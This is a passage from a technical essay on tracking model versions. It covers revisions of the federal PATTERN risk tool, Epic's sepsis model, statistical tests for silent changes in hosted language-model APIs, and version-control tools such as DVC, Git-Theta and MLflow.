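The Bureau corrected the points and the cut-off and called the result version 1.2-R, for "revised". The weights stayed the same, although the reviewers had shown that these came from wrongly measured variables. The Department wanted to consult outside experts and get the Attorney General's approval before changing the weights. The Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report April 2022* (2022) dates the full introduction of version 1.2-R to June 2021. It also records the reviewers' view that the version was "not a viable option for continued use" because of the errors behind it. The Bureau used the version until May 2022, about 16 months after the Institute reported the errors.

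The Bureau also stopped scoring by hand. By August 2021, staff could press a button to have software calculate the score from the Bureau's databases. The new software and the researchers' simulator both calculated the score but were written in different programming languages, so the Bureau adjusted both until they gave the same results. Automated scoring removed arithmetic mistakes by staff, but made the score depend on which database supplied each item. For version 1.3, for example, the Bureau took education status from a system updated daily instead of a form that could be a year old.

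The reviewers built the final version 1.3 from a newly assembled dataset, so it differed from the provisional one. The 10.9% and 9.8% therefore describe a change to a version that nobody deployed. In the December 2021 review, the AUCs for version 1.3 ranged from 0.75 to 0.79 when the reviewers used each person's last assessment before release. These are close to the figures for version 1.2. As in the retraining experiments, versions with similar average accuracy can give many individuals different results.

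Scores from a person's first assessment were less accurate, with AUCs from 0.71 to 0.76, so the headline figure may not apply to the score of a prisoner in the first year of a sentence.

The Attorney General then changed version 1.3's cut-offs for the two general tables in April 2022, before the Bureau began using the new version, to let more people earn the extra credits and to reduce racial disparities in who qualified. The version number stayed the same. In the men's general table, the low category ran from 12 to 32 points in the December 2021 review. It runs from 6 to 39 in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024).

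A hypothetical prisoner illustrates the effect. He is 35, has 7 to 9 criminal history points, finished high school, needs no drug treatment, and scores zero on everything else.

| Item in the men's general table | Version 1.2-R | Version 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Age 30–40 | 21 | 21 |
| Criminal history, 7–9 points | 24 | 24 |
| High school diploma | −4 | −2 |
| No need for drug treatment | −9 | −6 |
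| Total | 32 | 37 |
| Category with the cut-offs published in 2021 | Medium | Medium |
| Category with the April 2022 cut-offs | – | Low |

His violent score is low in both versions, so his risk category depends on the general table. His general score went up by five points, but in May 2022 he moved down to low risk and could begin to qualify for the extra credits. A record of "PATTERN 1.3, score 37" would not be enough to work out his category.

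The new cut-offs had a large effect on the whole population. On the general table, with the December 2021 cut-offs, 43% of men released in fiscal year 2017 were at minimum or low risk at their last assessment. With the new cut-offs, the share was 52% among men released in 2019, although their average score was slightly higher. The AUC does not depend on cut-offs, so the change did not affect the published accuracy figures. But the December 2021 review also reported how many people in each category reoffended, and for the general tables those rates do not describe the categories the Bureau uses.

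The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers publishes scoring sheets so that lawyers can check a client's result. Its *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets* avoid the ambiguity by giving both the version number and the date from which the new cut-offs apply, May 7, 2022.

The August 2024 review is the newest revalidation of PATTERN in the Federal Bureau of Prisons' online list, *AG Reports on FSA*. It tested version 1.3 on 40,293 people released in fiscal year 2019 and found AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776. The general tables still overestimated risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners who had the same score. The reviewers had found the same pattern in version 1.2, so correcting the errors did not cause or remove it. Version 1.3 was still the latest version when GAO reported in January 2026.

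The Federal Bureau of Prisons' current policy, *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), has a number and a date, but refers readers to the Bureau's public and internal web pages for the scoring criteria. The Bureau can edit these pages without issuing a new policy, so a lawyer who wants to check a score years later should save a dated copy of the criteria.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

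The hospital case raises a different problem with version numbers. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, provides hospitals with a commercial model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches it.

Epic developed version 1 of its sepsis model centrally, fitting a form of logistic regression to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and supplied the resulting model to its customers. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 reported by Epic. At a threshold of 6, the model generated alerts for 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

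Those stays were from 2018 and 2019. Epic's overhaul of the model became public in 2022, so the Michigan results apply to version 1. Readers can work this out from the dates, but in a study of hospitals that were switching from one version to the other, dates would identify the version less reliably than a version number.

According to a 2022 report by the health news outlet STAT, Epic changed the definition of sepsis onset for version 2 and made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Relying on these orders had been a weakness, because a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, and an alert at that point comes too late to be much help. Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients' data before using it.

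Under that arrangement, two hospitals can both run version 2 with different learned parameters. "Version 2" identifies a design and a training procedure, but not a particular trained model. A study at one hospital therefore cannot establish how accurate the model is at another. A useful citation would include the hospital, the training date and the threshold as well as the version number.

The new definition of sepsis onset also makes the two versions harder to compare. If one study measures version 1 against the old definition and another measures version 2 against the new one, the difference in AUC could come from the model, the definition or the patients. A fair test would run both versions on the same hospital stays and measure both against the same definition.

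### How the reviewers found the errors, and how common such errors are

Hester and Labrecque found PATTERN's errors because they had the developers' data, analysis files and supporting documents. A careful outsider might have noticed that one row of points for women matched the row for men, but could not have known which row was wrong without the code. The published reports gave no sign that "age at assessment" meant age at release, or that one day of work counted as a whole programme. Hester and Labrecque also needed the Bureau's records of individual prisoners to find the mismatches in hand scoring.

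The analysis code was therefore essential to the review, and a well-kept Git history would have helped. But most of the errors became visible only when the reviewers compared the code with the data, the published tables, the scoring sheet and the recorded results.

Neither case shows how often such errors occur. PATTERN's developers worked to a legal deadline that a government shutdown had made tighter, which may have made mistakes more likely. The tool also has unusually thorough public documentation, because the law requires an annual review. A company could correct a wrong row in its own scoring table without telling anyone, or miss the error because it never compared the table with the code.

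## Tests of hosted models: one name, changing behaviour

Suppose the bank from the loan example also sorts customer messages into complaints and ordinary enquiries. It sends each message through an API to a language model on another company's servers and gets back a label. Git can hold everything the bank wrote, including the program, the instructions to the model and the model's name. The learned parameters stay on the provider's machines, so the bank cannot compute their hash and can only send messages and look at the answers.

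### What a model name fixes

An undated name such as "gpt-4o" can refer to different fixed versions, or snapshots, over time. OpenAI's GPT-4o has snapshots from May, August and November 2024, and the default could change with each release, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026). If the bank's code uses the undated name, as is common in open-source applications, the model can change without a commit.

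Providers can also switch the model behind a name, even when the name specifies a size and version. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that on January 29, 2026, the provider Together AI redirected "Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3" to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice as large. Together AI listed the switch in its public changelog, but nothing in a customer's own repository would have shown it.

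The same weights can also give different answers. Providers can quantize a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save money. They can change the serving software or the type of GPU, which alters the rounding. They can filter answers or put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the customer's text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of the chatbot Grok on X.

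Faults can have similar effects. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, was giving worse answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists the three causes Anthropic found: requests sent to the wrong servers, answers containing odd characters or broken code, and a tendency to select lower-quality responses. Chauvin and colleagues note that the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. Two customers using the same model name on the same day could therefore have received answers of different quality.

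A product can also change while the API stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three changes that affected the company's programming tool and two related products but not the API, so tests through the API would have missed these changes.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of hosted versions, now mainly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A developer who used an undated model name could have moved from the March snapshot to the June one without editing any code. OpenAI openly distinguished the snapshots, so the comparison does not show a secret change.

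On one task, deciding whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. The first version of the paper they were criticising had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the two versions were equally bad at the task.

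The 84% and 51% figures come from a revised version of the paper, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. Its counts make it possible to separate the results for primes from those for composites.

| GPT-4 snapshot | Primes labelled correctly | Composites labelled correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The March version did better on composites in the revised paper than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, probably because their test left out numbers with factors below 30. The revised paper's composites included even numbers and multiples of 5, which are easy to recognise.

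Whether GPT-4 got worse at this task depends on the mix of primes and composites in the test, because primes alone would show a collapse and composites alone would show an improvement. GPT-4 certainly changed, since the two snapshots must have given different answers for at least 62% of the numbers.

A change in answer format explains another apparent decline. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, despite being told to return only code, and the code couldn't run with the marks in place. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version's share was 70%, up from 52% for the earlier version, so GPT-4 had become better at writing code.

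A change in output format can still break a classifier. If the bank's program expects the single word "complaint" and the new version returns "This is a complaint.", the program may stop or misfile the message.

Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 tests today because, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, neither snapshot is still available. A customer can rely on a dated name only while the provider keeps that snapshot running, which in 2023 meant a few months at OpenAI.

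### How many stored answers are enough

A change is easiest to detect when an unchanged classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. The bank can then store a random sample of its messages with the labels the service returned, and send the messages again later. If even one label differs, the service has changed.

If all the labels match, the conclusion depends on the size of the sample. Suppose the churn between the old and new versions is d. The chance that n random inputs all miss the difference is

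(1 − d)ⁿ.

If the churn is 2%, the chance that 149 random inputs all show no difference is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or 0.0493. The bank therefore needs 149 random inputs with stored answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the churn d, so it grows quickly as the churn gets smaller.

| Churn between versions | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of detection |
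|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The calculation works only if the sample is drawn at random from the messages the bank receives. Even then, the sample can miss a large change that affects a small group. Suppose that 1% of messages are in Welsh, and that a new version changes 30% of their labels and no other labels. Overall churn is 0.3%, and a sample of 149 messages would miss the change 64% of the time. A separate sample of just nine Welsh messages would catch it more than 95% of the time.

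If the service returns a score as well as a label, the bank should store both. Retraining usually changes most scores at least slightly, so a few inputs may be enough to detect a change in the model even if their labels stay the same.

### When an unchanged model gives different answers

Most hosted language models do not give the same answer every time. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, usually picking each one at random according to its estimated probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero is meant to remove this randomness, but some variation remains. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect rounding in the model's calculations. Successive requests may also go to different GPUs.

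Chen and colleagues measured this variation with 1,506 multiple-choice survey questions. When they ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers differed between runs, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than chance would explain. At the same-version rates, sending 149 stored inputs to an unchanged model would produce about 4 to 10 differences, so a single difference would not show that the model had changed.

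The bank would have to show more differences than usual. Suppose an unchanged model contradicts its earlier answers on 5% of messages, and a new version raises this to 7%. To have a 95% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the bank would need about 1,500 messages, ten times as many as in the deterministic case, even if it already knew the 5% figure precisely.

### Model equality testing

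A more general approach compares the whole distribution of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test. One sample comes from the API under test, and the other comes from a reference, which can be the tester's own copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution.

Long answers are rarely identical, so the test measures how similar they are. A function k counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. The test then estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

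MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)].

Here p and p′ are two independent answers from the reference, q and q′ are two from the API, and E is the average over many such pairs. If the distributions are the same, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from one source, and the MMD is zero.

For a one-word label, k is 1 if two labels match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the reference gives an ambiguous message the label "complaint" 90% of the time and the API does so 80% of the time. Two reference labels match with probability 0.82, two API labels with probability 0.68, and a reference label and an API label with probability 0.74. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02.

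An MMD estimated from a limited sample can be above zero by chance. To allow for this, the tester can pool the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and recalculate the MMD for each split. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a value at least as high as the original, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their text). With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

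In summer 2024, the team tested 31 commercial endpoints, each of which is one model served by one provider. The models were four versions of Llama, whose weights Meta publishes. The team flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights, and 11 of the 31 did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All endpoints from the provider Perplexity failed, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

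A test can flag a hosted model even when the provider has not substituted a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, and attributes them to differences in serving software. Such differences still matter to customers who want stable answers, though they would be wrong to accuse the provider of substitution. The paper also reports that the test detected changes to some smaller models less than 20% of the time.

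*DiFR* (2025) describes a later test by Zhu and colleagues that takes only one API answer per prompt and ranks it against answers from a local copy of the model, usually 100 of them. If the API serves the same model as the local copy, every rank is equally likely. The test requires a local copy, so customers cannot use it on a model whose weights are secret.

### Continuous monitoring in 2025 and 2026

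Checking a model every hour with Gao and colleagues' test would cost about $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues reduced this to $0.14 in their 2025 paper by sending the prompt "x", requesting a single token, and recording the log probabilities, which are the model's scores for the most likely tokens. These scores vary slightly between requests, so the method compares their averages over time. In controlled tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

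The team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Models with published weights accounted for 34 of the suspected changes, so customers should not assume that an open model stays the same when someone else hosts it.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two companies replied that they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. At least one change was probably superficial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed.

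Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin and colleagues developed a method in 2026 that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely answer. At temperature zero, rounding is enough to make both tokens appear across repeated requests. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

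The team found such prompts by sending random short inputs three times each and keeping those that gave more than one answer. They then checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, including the redirected Mistral model. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The two studies used different endpoints and different rules for counting a change, so the figures don't show that changes became more common.

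These prompts are useful because they are unusually sensitive to changes in the model, but for the same reason they cannot show how many ordinary messages would get a new label. The bank could use them as a cheap check and resend its stored messages whenever the check detected a change.

### Version changes among essay graders

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows more clearly how much a version change can affect scores. Sunkavalli fixed the audit's hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Twelve language models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The audit included five pairs of older and newer models.

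The table shows two measures of agreement with human scores. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Correlation is not affected by how strict a grader is overall.

| Older and newer version | Change in average score | Weighted kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 → 0.25 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
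| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

All five changes in average score were larger than chance would explain. With a pass mark of 600, an essay that scored 700 under Sonnet 4.5 would fail under Sonnet 4.6 if its score fell by the average 133 points.

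Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which a new version becomes stricter or more lenient while weighted kappa stays about the same. The prediction failed because kappa changed in four of the five pairs, and the result for the Llama pair was inconclusive. But correlation changed by no more than 0.03 in any pair. A school that tracked only correlation would have seen Sonnet 4.6 as a slight improvement.

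The models in each pair had different names, so the audit measured the effect of known upgrades. To check for unannounced changes during the study, Sunkavalli had each model grade the same 12 essays at temperature zero at the start, at the change of day and at the end. In a later round, the provider rejected all 12 requests to Sonnet 4 because it had restricted access to it as a "legacy" model, which any user would have noticed without a special test. The checks found no silent change, so it is unclear whether they would have caught one. If the answers had been yes-or-no labels, 12 inputs would have given a 95% chance of detection only for churn of about 22% or more. Essay scores contain more information, so the real check was probably more sensitive.

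Sunkavalli also used the collected scores to test a monitor that grades the same 20 essays with both versions and compares the average scores. It detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. The monitor works with far fewer than 149 inputs because many scores moved in the same direction, whereas a label changes only if a case crosses a threshold.

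### What the answers cannot establish

None of these tests can identify why a model's answers changed, because new weights, lower precision, a different system prompt or a routing fault could all produce the same result. Sunkavalli accessed every model through one hosting platform, Amazon Bedrock, and could not separate the effect of new weights from that of new serving software.

Matching answers do not prove that two models are identical either. If 149 stored answers from a deterministic classifier all match, the bank can be reasonably confident that churn is below 2%, but the models could still differ on other inputs. Even unlimited data may not help if the test does not measure the relevant difference. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. They never give the same answer, yet their MMD in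 Gao and colleagues' test is exactly zero because each word is equally common at each position.

A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model. It could easily spot an hourly request for one token after the letter "x", but would find it much harder to identify test prompts that are real customer messages mixed into normal traffic.

The bank can avoid most of these problems by running a model with published weights on its own machines, where it can save the files and control the software. If it uses a closed model, it depends on the provider for any proof of which version ran. At the time of each decision, it should also save the message, the full answer, the date, the model name and the settings, since it may not be able to run that model again when a customer complains.

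## Systems that add data, weights and results to the code record

Unlike a customer of a hosted model, a bank that trains its own classifier can save every file involved. It then has to link those files so that someone can trace a decision back to the code, data and parameters behind it. Two kinds of system do this. One keeps Git as the main record and commits small text files that identify large files stored elsewhere. The other keeps a separate database with an entry for each training run, in which the Git commit is one field.

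### DVC: hashes in Git, data elsewhere

DVC (Data Version Control) is a free tool that dates from 2017 and now belongs to the company lakeFS. *Reproducible machine learning analyses*, a chapter in the handbook for a similar tool called DataLad, works through a DVC project that classifies photographs of ten kinds of object.

When a user adds a data folder, DVC computes its hash, copies the files into a cache and makes Git ignore the originals. It also writes a small text file containing the folder's path and hash. The user commits this text file and uploads the cache to separate storage, such as a cloud service. Anyone who checks out that commit can use the hash to fetch the matching data.

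Git no longer tracks the folder's contents. In the example, after someone deletes one picture, DVC's status command reports that the folder has changed, but Git's status command reports nothing. A developer used to relying on Git could check only its status and believe that the data had not changed.

DVC can also record how each file was produced. The user divides the work into stages and declares the command that each stage runs, the files it reads and the files it writes. These declarations go into dvc.yaml. When a stage runs, DVC writes the hashes of the declared files to a second file, dvc.lock. The entry for the first stage in the example has one hash for a folder of 13,397 files, one for the script that processed them, and one for each of the two tables it produced. The user commits both DVC files, so a single Git commit identifies the data, the code and the trained classifier.

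On the next run, DVC compares the current hashes with those in dvc.lock and runs only the stages whose inputs have changed. This saves time and helps prevent training on an outdated intermediate file. But it works only if each stage declares all its inputs, and two stages in the example do not. The training stage declares its script and a table of file names, but not the pictures that the script opens. If someone replaced a picture and kept its name, the table would stay the same and DVC would skip retraining. The evaluation stage declares its script and the classifier but not the test data, so if someone changed the test set, the old accuracy of 69% would stay in the record.

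The example also leaves out library versions, which a team could include by declaring a package lock file as an input. DVC hashes files with MD5, which reliably detects accidental changes but is weaker against fraud, because someone who prepares two files together can give them the same hash.

### Storing weights through Git

Git Large File Storage (Git LFS) works similarly for single files. When a user adds a large file, a filter program copies it to a local folder and gives Git a small pointer file containing its hash and size. Git LFS uploads the large file to its own server when the user shares the commit, and a second filter restores it when someone checks out the commit. Kandpal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the Hugging Face Hub, DVC and MLflow all treated a saved model as one large file with no internal structure. Changing one parameter therefore takes as much storage as changing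 all of them.

The Git extension Git-Theta splits a model into parameter groups, such as the weights of one layer, and stores only the groups that have changed. It can also list those groups when a user compares two versions. Its developers tested it on six successive versions of a language model with three billion parameters. Git LFS stored 11.4 GB for each version, a total of 68.4 GB. The developers' paper gives the total as 57.0 GB, which leaves out one version. Git-Theta needed 41.5 GB for all six, about 39% less than the full Git LFS total.

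Most of the saving came from two versions in which only a small part of the model had changed. One of them took 0.27 GB. Where training had changed all the parameters, Git-Theta still stored about 10 GB. It was also slower throughout, and adding a version took 4 to 16 minutes, compared with about two and a half for Git LFS.

Git-Theta also uses a hash that usually stays the same when parameter values are almost equal, because different machines can produce slightly different numbers when they rebuild the same parameters. These differences rarely affect predictions, but further training can amplify them. A team that needs bit-for-bit copies should keep an ordinary hash as well.

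### ModelHub and ModelDB

Systems of the second kind treat the trained model, and not the source code, as the thing that has versions. Miao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Unified Data and Lifecycle Management for Deep Learning*, describe an early one called ModelHub. They had seen researchers track their experiments in spreadsheets, next to folders of scripts, logs and saved weights. ModelHub replaces the spreadsheet with a database in which each version has a name, an identifier and four parts:

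version = (N, W, M, F).

N is the network definition (the layers and how they connect), and W is the weights. M is metadata, including hyperparameters, loss and accuracy, that the system extracts from the training logs. F is a list of associated files, such as scripts and datasets. A separate table records which version came from which.

For the loan classifier, N would be the formula for the probability of default and W would be −2 and 4. The record has no separate place for the mean and the threshold, so it would include them only if someone had put them in a file and added that file to F, although both affect decisions as much as W does.

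ModelHub lets users search for models by their properties, such as all models created after a certain date that have a certain type of layer. Its commands imitate Git's, and it uses Git internally to track changes to ordinary files.

Much of the paper is about storing weights compactly. At reduced precision, the weights of three image classifiers took up about a twentieth of the space without a significant loss of accuracy. But individual answers can change even when average accuracy barely does, so a bank that kept only the reduced-precision copy might be unable to reproduce a disputed decision.

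ModelHub, by Miao and colleagues, partly solves this problem. It can store each number in pieces and read only the most significant piece at first, which gives a range for each weight. It then calculates the range of possible outputs and reads the rest only if the label is still uncertain. Suppose the bank knew only that one parameter was between −2.01 and −1.99 and the other between 3.99 and 4.01. For an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.45, the quantity inside σ would be between −0.2145 and −0.1855. Both values give a probability below 0.5, so the decision is certain. At a ratio of 0.50, the range would be −0.015 to 0.015, so the bank would need the exact parameters.

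ModelDB, which MIT researchers presented in 2016, put more emphasis on automatic capture. Its add-ons for scikit-learn and Spark, a system for processing large datasets, logged models as ordinary training programs created them.

### MLflow in 2026

MLflow is a widely used open-source system of the same kind. Its basic unit is the run, one execution of a training program. According to MLflow's tracking documentation, a run records settings, metrics, start and end times, and output files called artefacts, such as the model's weights. An experiment groups the runs for one task. With some libraries, adding one line to the program logs settings, metrics and models automatically.

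A team can then add a model to MLflow's model registry, which numbers the versions under each model name sequentially, starting at 1. The registry links each version to the run, notebook or logged model that produced it. A team can also give a version an alias, such as "champion", and later move the alias to another version. A server that loads "champion" then switches to the new model without a code change. Because an alias can move, like a Git branch name, a record of a decision should include the version number.

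According to MLflow's registry documentation, these links let users trace exactly how a model was trained, with what data and settings. This works only if the model is linked to a run and the run recorded the data. In MLflow 3, the current generation, a program can log a model without starting a run, as Databricks' *Get started with MLflow 3 for models* explains, so a version number does not prove that anyone recorded the training.

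MLflow now records more Git information than it once did. According to an older edition of its documentation, MLflow recorded the commit hash only for runs started from a specially packaged project. An experimental feature for language-model applications, available since version 3.4, records the branch, the commit and the text of any uncommitted changes. It creates a new application version whenever the branch or commit changes, or when the code goes from having no uncommitted changes to having some. MLflow could therefore file two different uncommitted edits to the same commit under one version, so committing before each run is still safer.

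### A bank-transaction classifier that uses both

Some teams combine the two designs. *Scalable and Weakly Supervised Bank Transaction Classification* (Toran, Van Der Walt and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that sorts bank transactions into categories such as rent. The team used Git for code, DVC for its hand-labelled data, and MLflow for models and their metadata.

MLflow gives each training run an identifier. The program saves the weights in MLflow, along with every value that preprocessing learned from the data, such as the mean and variance of a numerical column. When the prediction service starts, it downloads the best model version and these values. It also compares the hash of its current Git commit with the hash stored during training.

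This check addresses the mismatch between training and serving code described at the start. If an engineer changes how the program cleans transaction text and forgets to retrain, the hashes differ. Toran and colleagues write that the procedure ensures that the code and artefacts are identical to those used in training, but matching commits do not rule out uncommitted edits or different library versions. The check also flags harmless changes. Correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation changes the commit hash, and a team that often sees such mismatches may start to ignore them. Comparing hashes of only the relevant code files would avoid this.

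"Best model version" can also refer to different models over time. If a better model is added while the service is running, a copy of the service that restarts will load it, while the others may keep using the old one. The bank would need to save the version number with each prediction to know which model labelled a transaction.

### The loan example in DVC and MLflow

In the loan example, Git did not record the new mean of 0.55, which a scheduled job wrote to a file, or the lower threshold in the settings database.

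Suppose the bank had been using DVC and had declared one stage that calculates the mean and another that fits the two parameters. DVC would still miss the new mean, because it tracks only the files that someone has specified. If the job had overwritten a tracked copy in the project folder, running DVC's status command would show the difference, but the change would not appear in the history until someone committed an updated lock file.

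If the bank had used MLflow, its training program would have logged a run and registered the model as version 1. A job that only writes a number to a file creates no run, so MLflow would still list version 1 as the latest. The table also includes a better arrangement, in which the job runs the full training program whenever the data change.

| Change | DVC | MLflow |
|---|---|---|
| Job writes the mean to an untracked file | Missed | Missed |
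| Job overwrites a file that DVC tracks | Visible in DVC's status; in the history only after a commit | Missed |
| Job runs the full training program | In the history, if the job uses DVC and commits the lock file | New run; new version if the job registers the model |
| Manager lowers the threshold in the database | Missed | Missed |

Neither system can track the threshold because the server reads it from a database that neither one controls. A better tool would help only if the bank also changed where its server gets these values. If the server took the mean from the registered model, as the transaction classifier does, the job's file would have no effect until someone registered a new version. The threshold could also be stored in the model, or in a committed settings file. If risk staff need to change the threshold without engineers, the server can save the current value with every decision.

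### Live databases and deleted personal data

DVC computes hashes from files, but a lender's training data usually come from a database that changes every day. *MLCask* (Luo, Yeung and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for a hospital group with about 150 new inpatients a day. A dataset in this system can be a set of files or a database connection with a query.

A saved query can return different data when it is run again. Suppose the bank's query selects all loans issued in 2024 and marks those in default. It returns the same loans in March and June, but the labels differ because some borrowers default in between. MLCask's version numbers alone don't reveal this change. For tables, MLCask hashes the column names, which detects a new column but not new values. It does archive the output of each step, so the cleaned data from the March run would still exist.

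Either remedy suggested earlier, a saved copy of each training set or a database that can reproduce past data, would avoid the problem.

Deletion is harder. If a former applicant's data must be erased, the bank has to remove that person's row from every saved copy. This is easier with DVC than with data committed directly to Git, because the bank can delete the old files from storage and from each developer's cache without rewriting the Git history. With MLflow, the bank would have to check the artefacts of every run that saved training data.

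After the deletion, the old hash matches no existing file and nobody can retrain the old version exactly, but the bank can still re-run the saved classifier. The bank should keep the old hash with a note of the deletion, giving its date and the number of rows removed, so that an investigator can tell an authorised deletion from tampering.

### Runs that nobody logged

An engineer under pressure may train a model in a notebook and copy it straight to the server. MLflow has no record of this unless the notebook contains the logging code, and even MLflow's automatic logging requires someone to add a line to the program.

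DVC can detect that a tracked model file has changed, but not how it changed. It also has a command that records changed files in the lock file without rerunning the pipeline. This is convenient after a harmless edit, but using it on a model from elsewhere creates a record that pairs the model with code that did not produce it. Such a record is worse than none, because an investigator has no reason to doubt it.

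The best safeguard is to check models at deployment. If the server rejects any model without a registered version and a complete run record, engineers have a reason to log their work. This check cannot show that the record is accurate, and someone would have to repeat the training to verify it.

### One history or a searchable record

Keeping everything in Git gives a team one history and one way to approve changes. In *ML: Time to Embrace Version Control*, Palmieri (2018) proposes the demanding test of whether a team can recreate the whole system, including its data, settings and infrastructure, by running one command on one revision. If the code, the threshold and the data's hash are in the same commit, nobody has to work out which versions belong together. A colleague can review the change before it takes effect, and the team can undo it as a unit. This would have helped with AraBERT,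 whose code and weights were in two unconnected histories.

Review is less useful for data. A reviewer can see the old and new values of a threshold, but a new dataset appears in the commit only as a changed hash. The reviewer needs a summary of how the data changed, including the number of rows, the default rate and the means of the main columns. The team can generate this summary automatically and commit it with the hash.

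Supporters of a separate record argue that commits are poorly suited to recording training. A team may try hundreds of settings in a week and keep one. Developers are unlikely to commit every failed attempt, so the Git history tends to show only the settings they kept. A database of training runs includes the failures too, so a reviewer can see, for example, that a classifier's fairness score was the best of 50 runs.

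A database is also easier to search, including for people who do not use Git. *Gypscie* (Porto, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of models and data that a project in Rio de Janeiro uses to forecast heavy rain. Meteorologists who doubt a warning can look up how the model behind it was built. The project trains models on its own servers, on cloud services and on supercomputers, so a shared catalogue saves people from searching each one. However, users decide whether one item counts as a new version of another, so the version history is only as consistent as their choices.

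Git is a more reliable record than a run database, because changing an old commit changes its hash. An administrator can usually edit or delete an entry in a run database, and the change may leave no trace unless the database logs it.

The two designs can be used together, as the transaction classifier shows. For a small classifier with few experiments, Git and a tool like DVC are probably enough. A team that trains many models will want a run database as well. The team should store the commit hash in each run, and commit the run's identifier and the model's hash to Git when it deploys a model. If someone later edits the database entry, the committed hash will still identify the model that the team approved.

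### What the system papers measured

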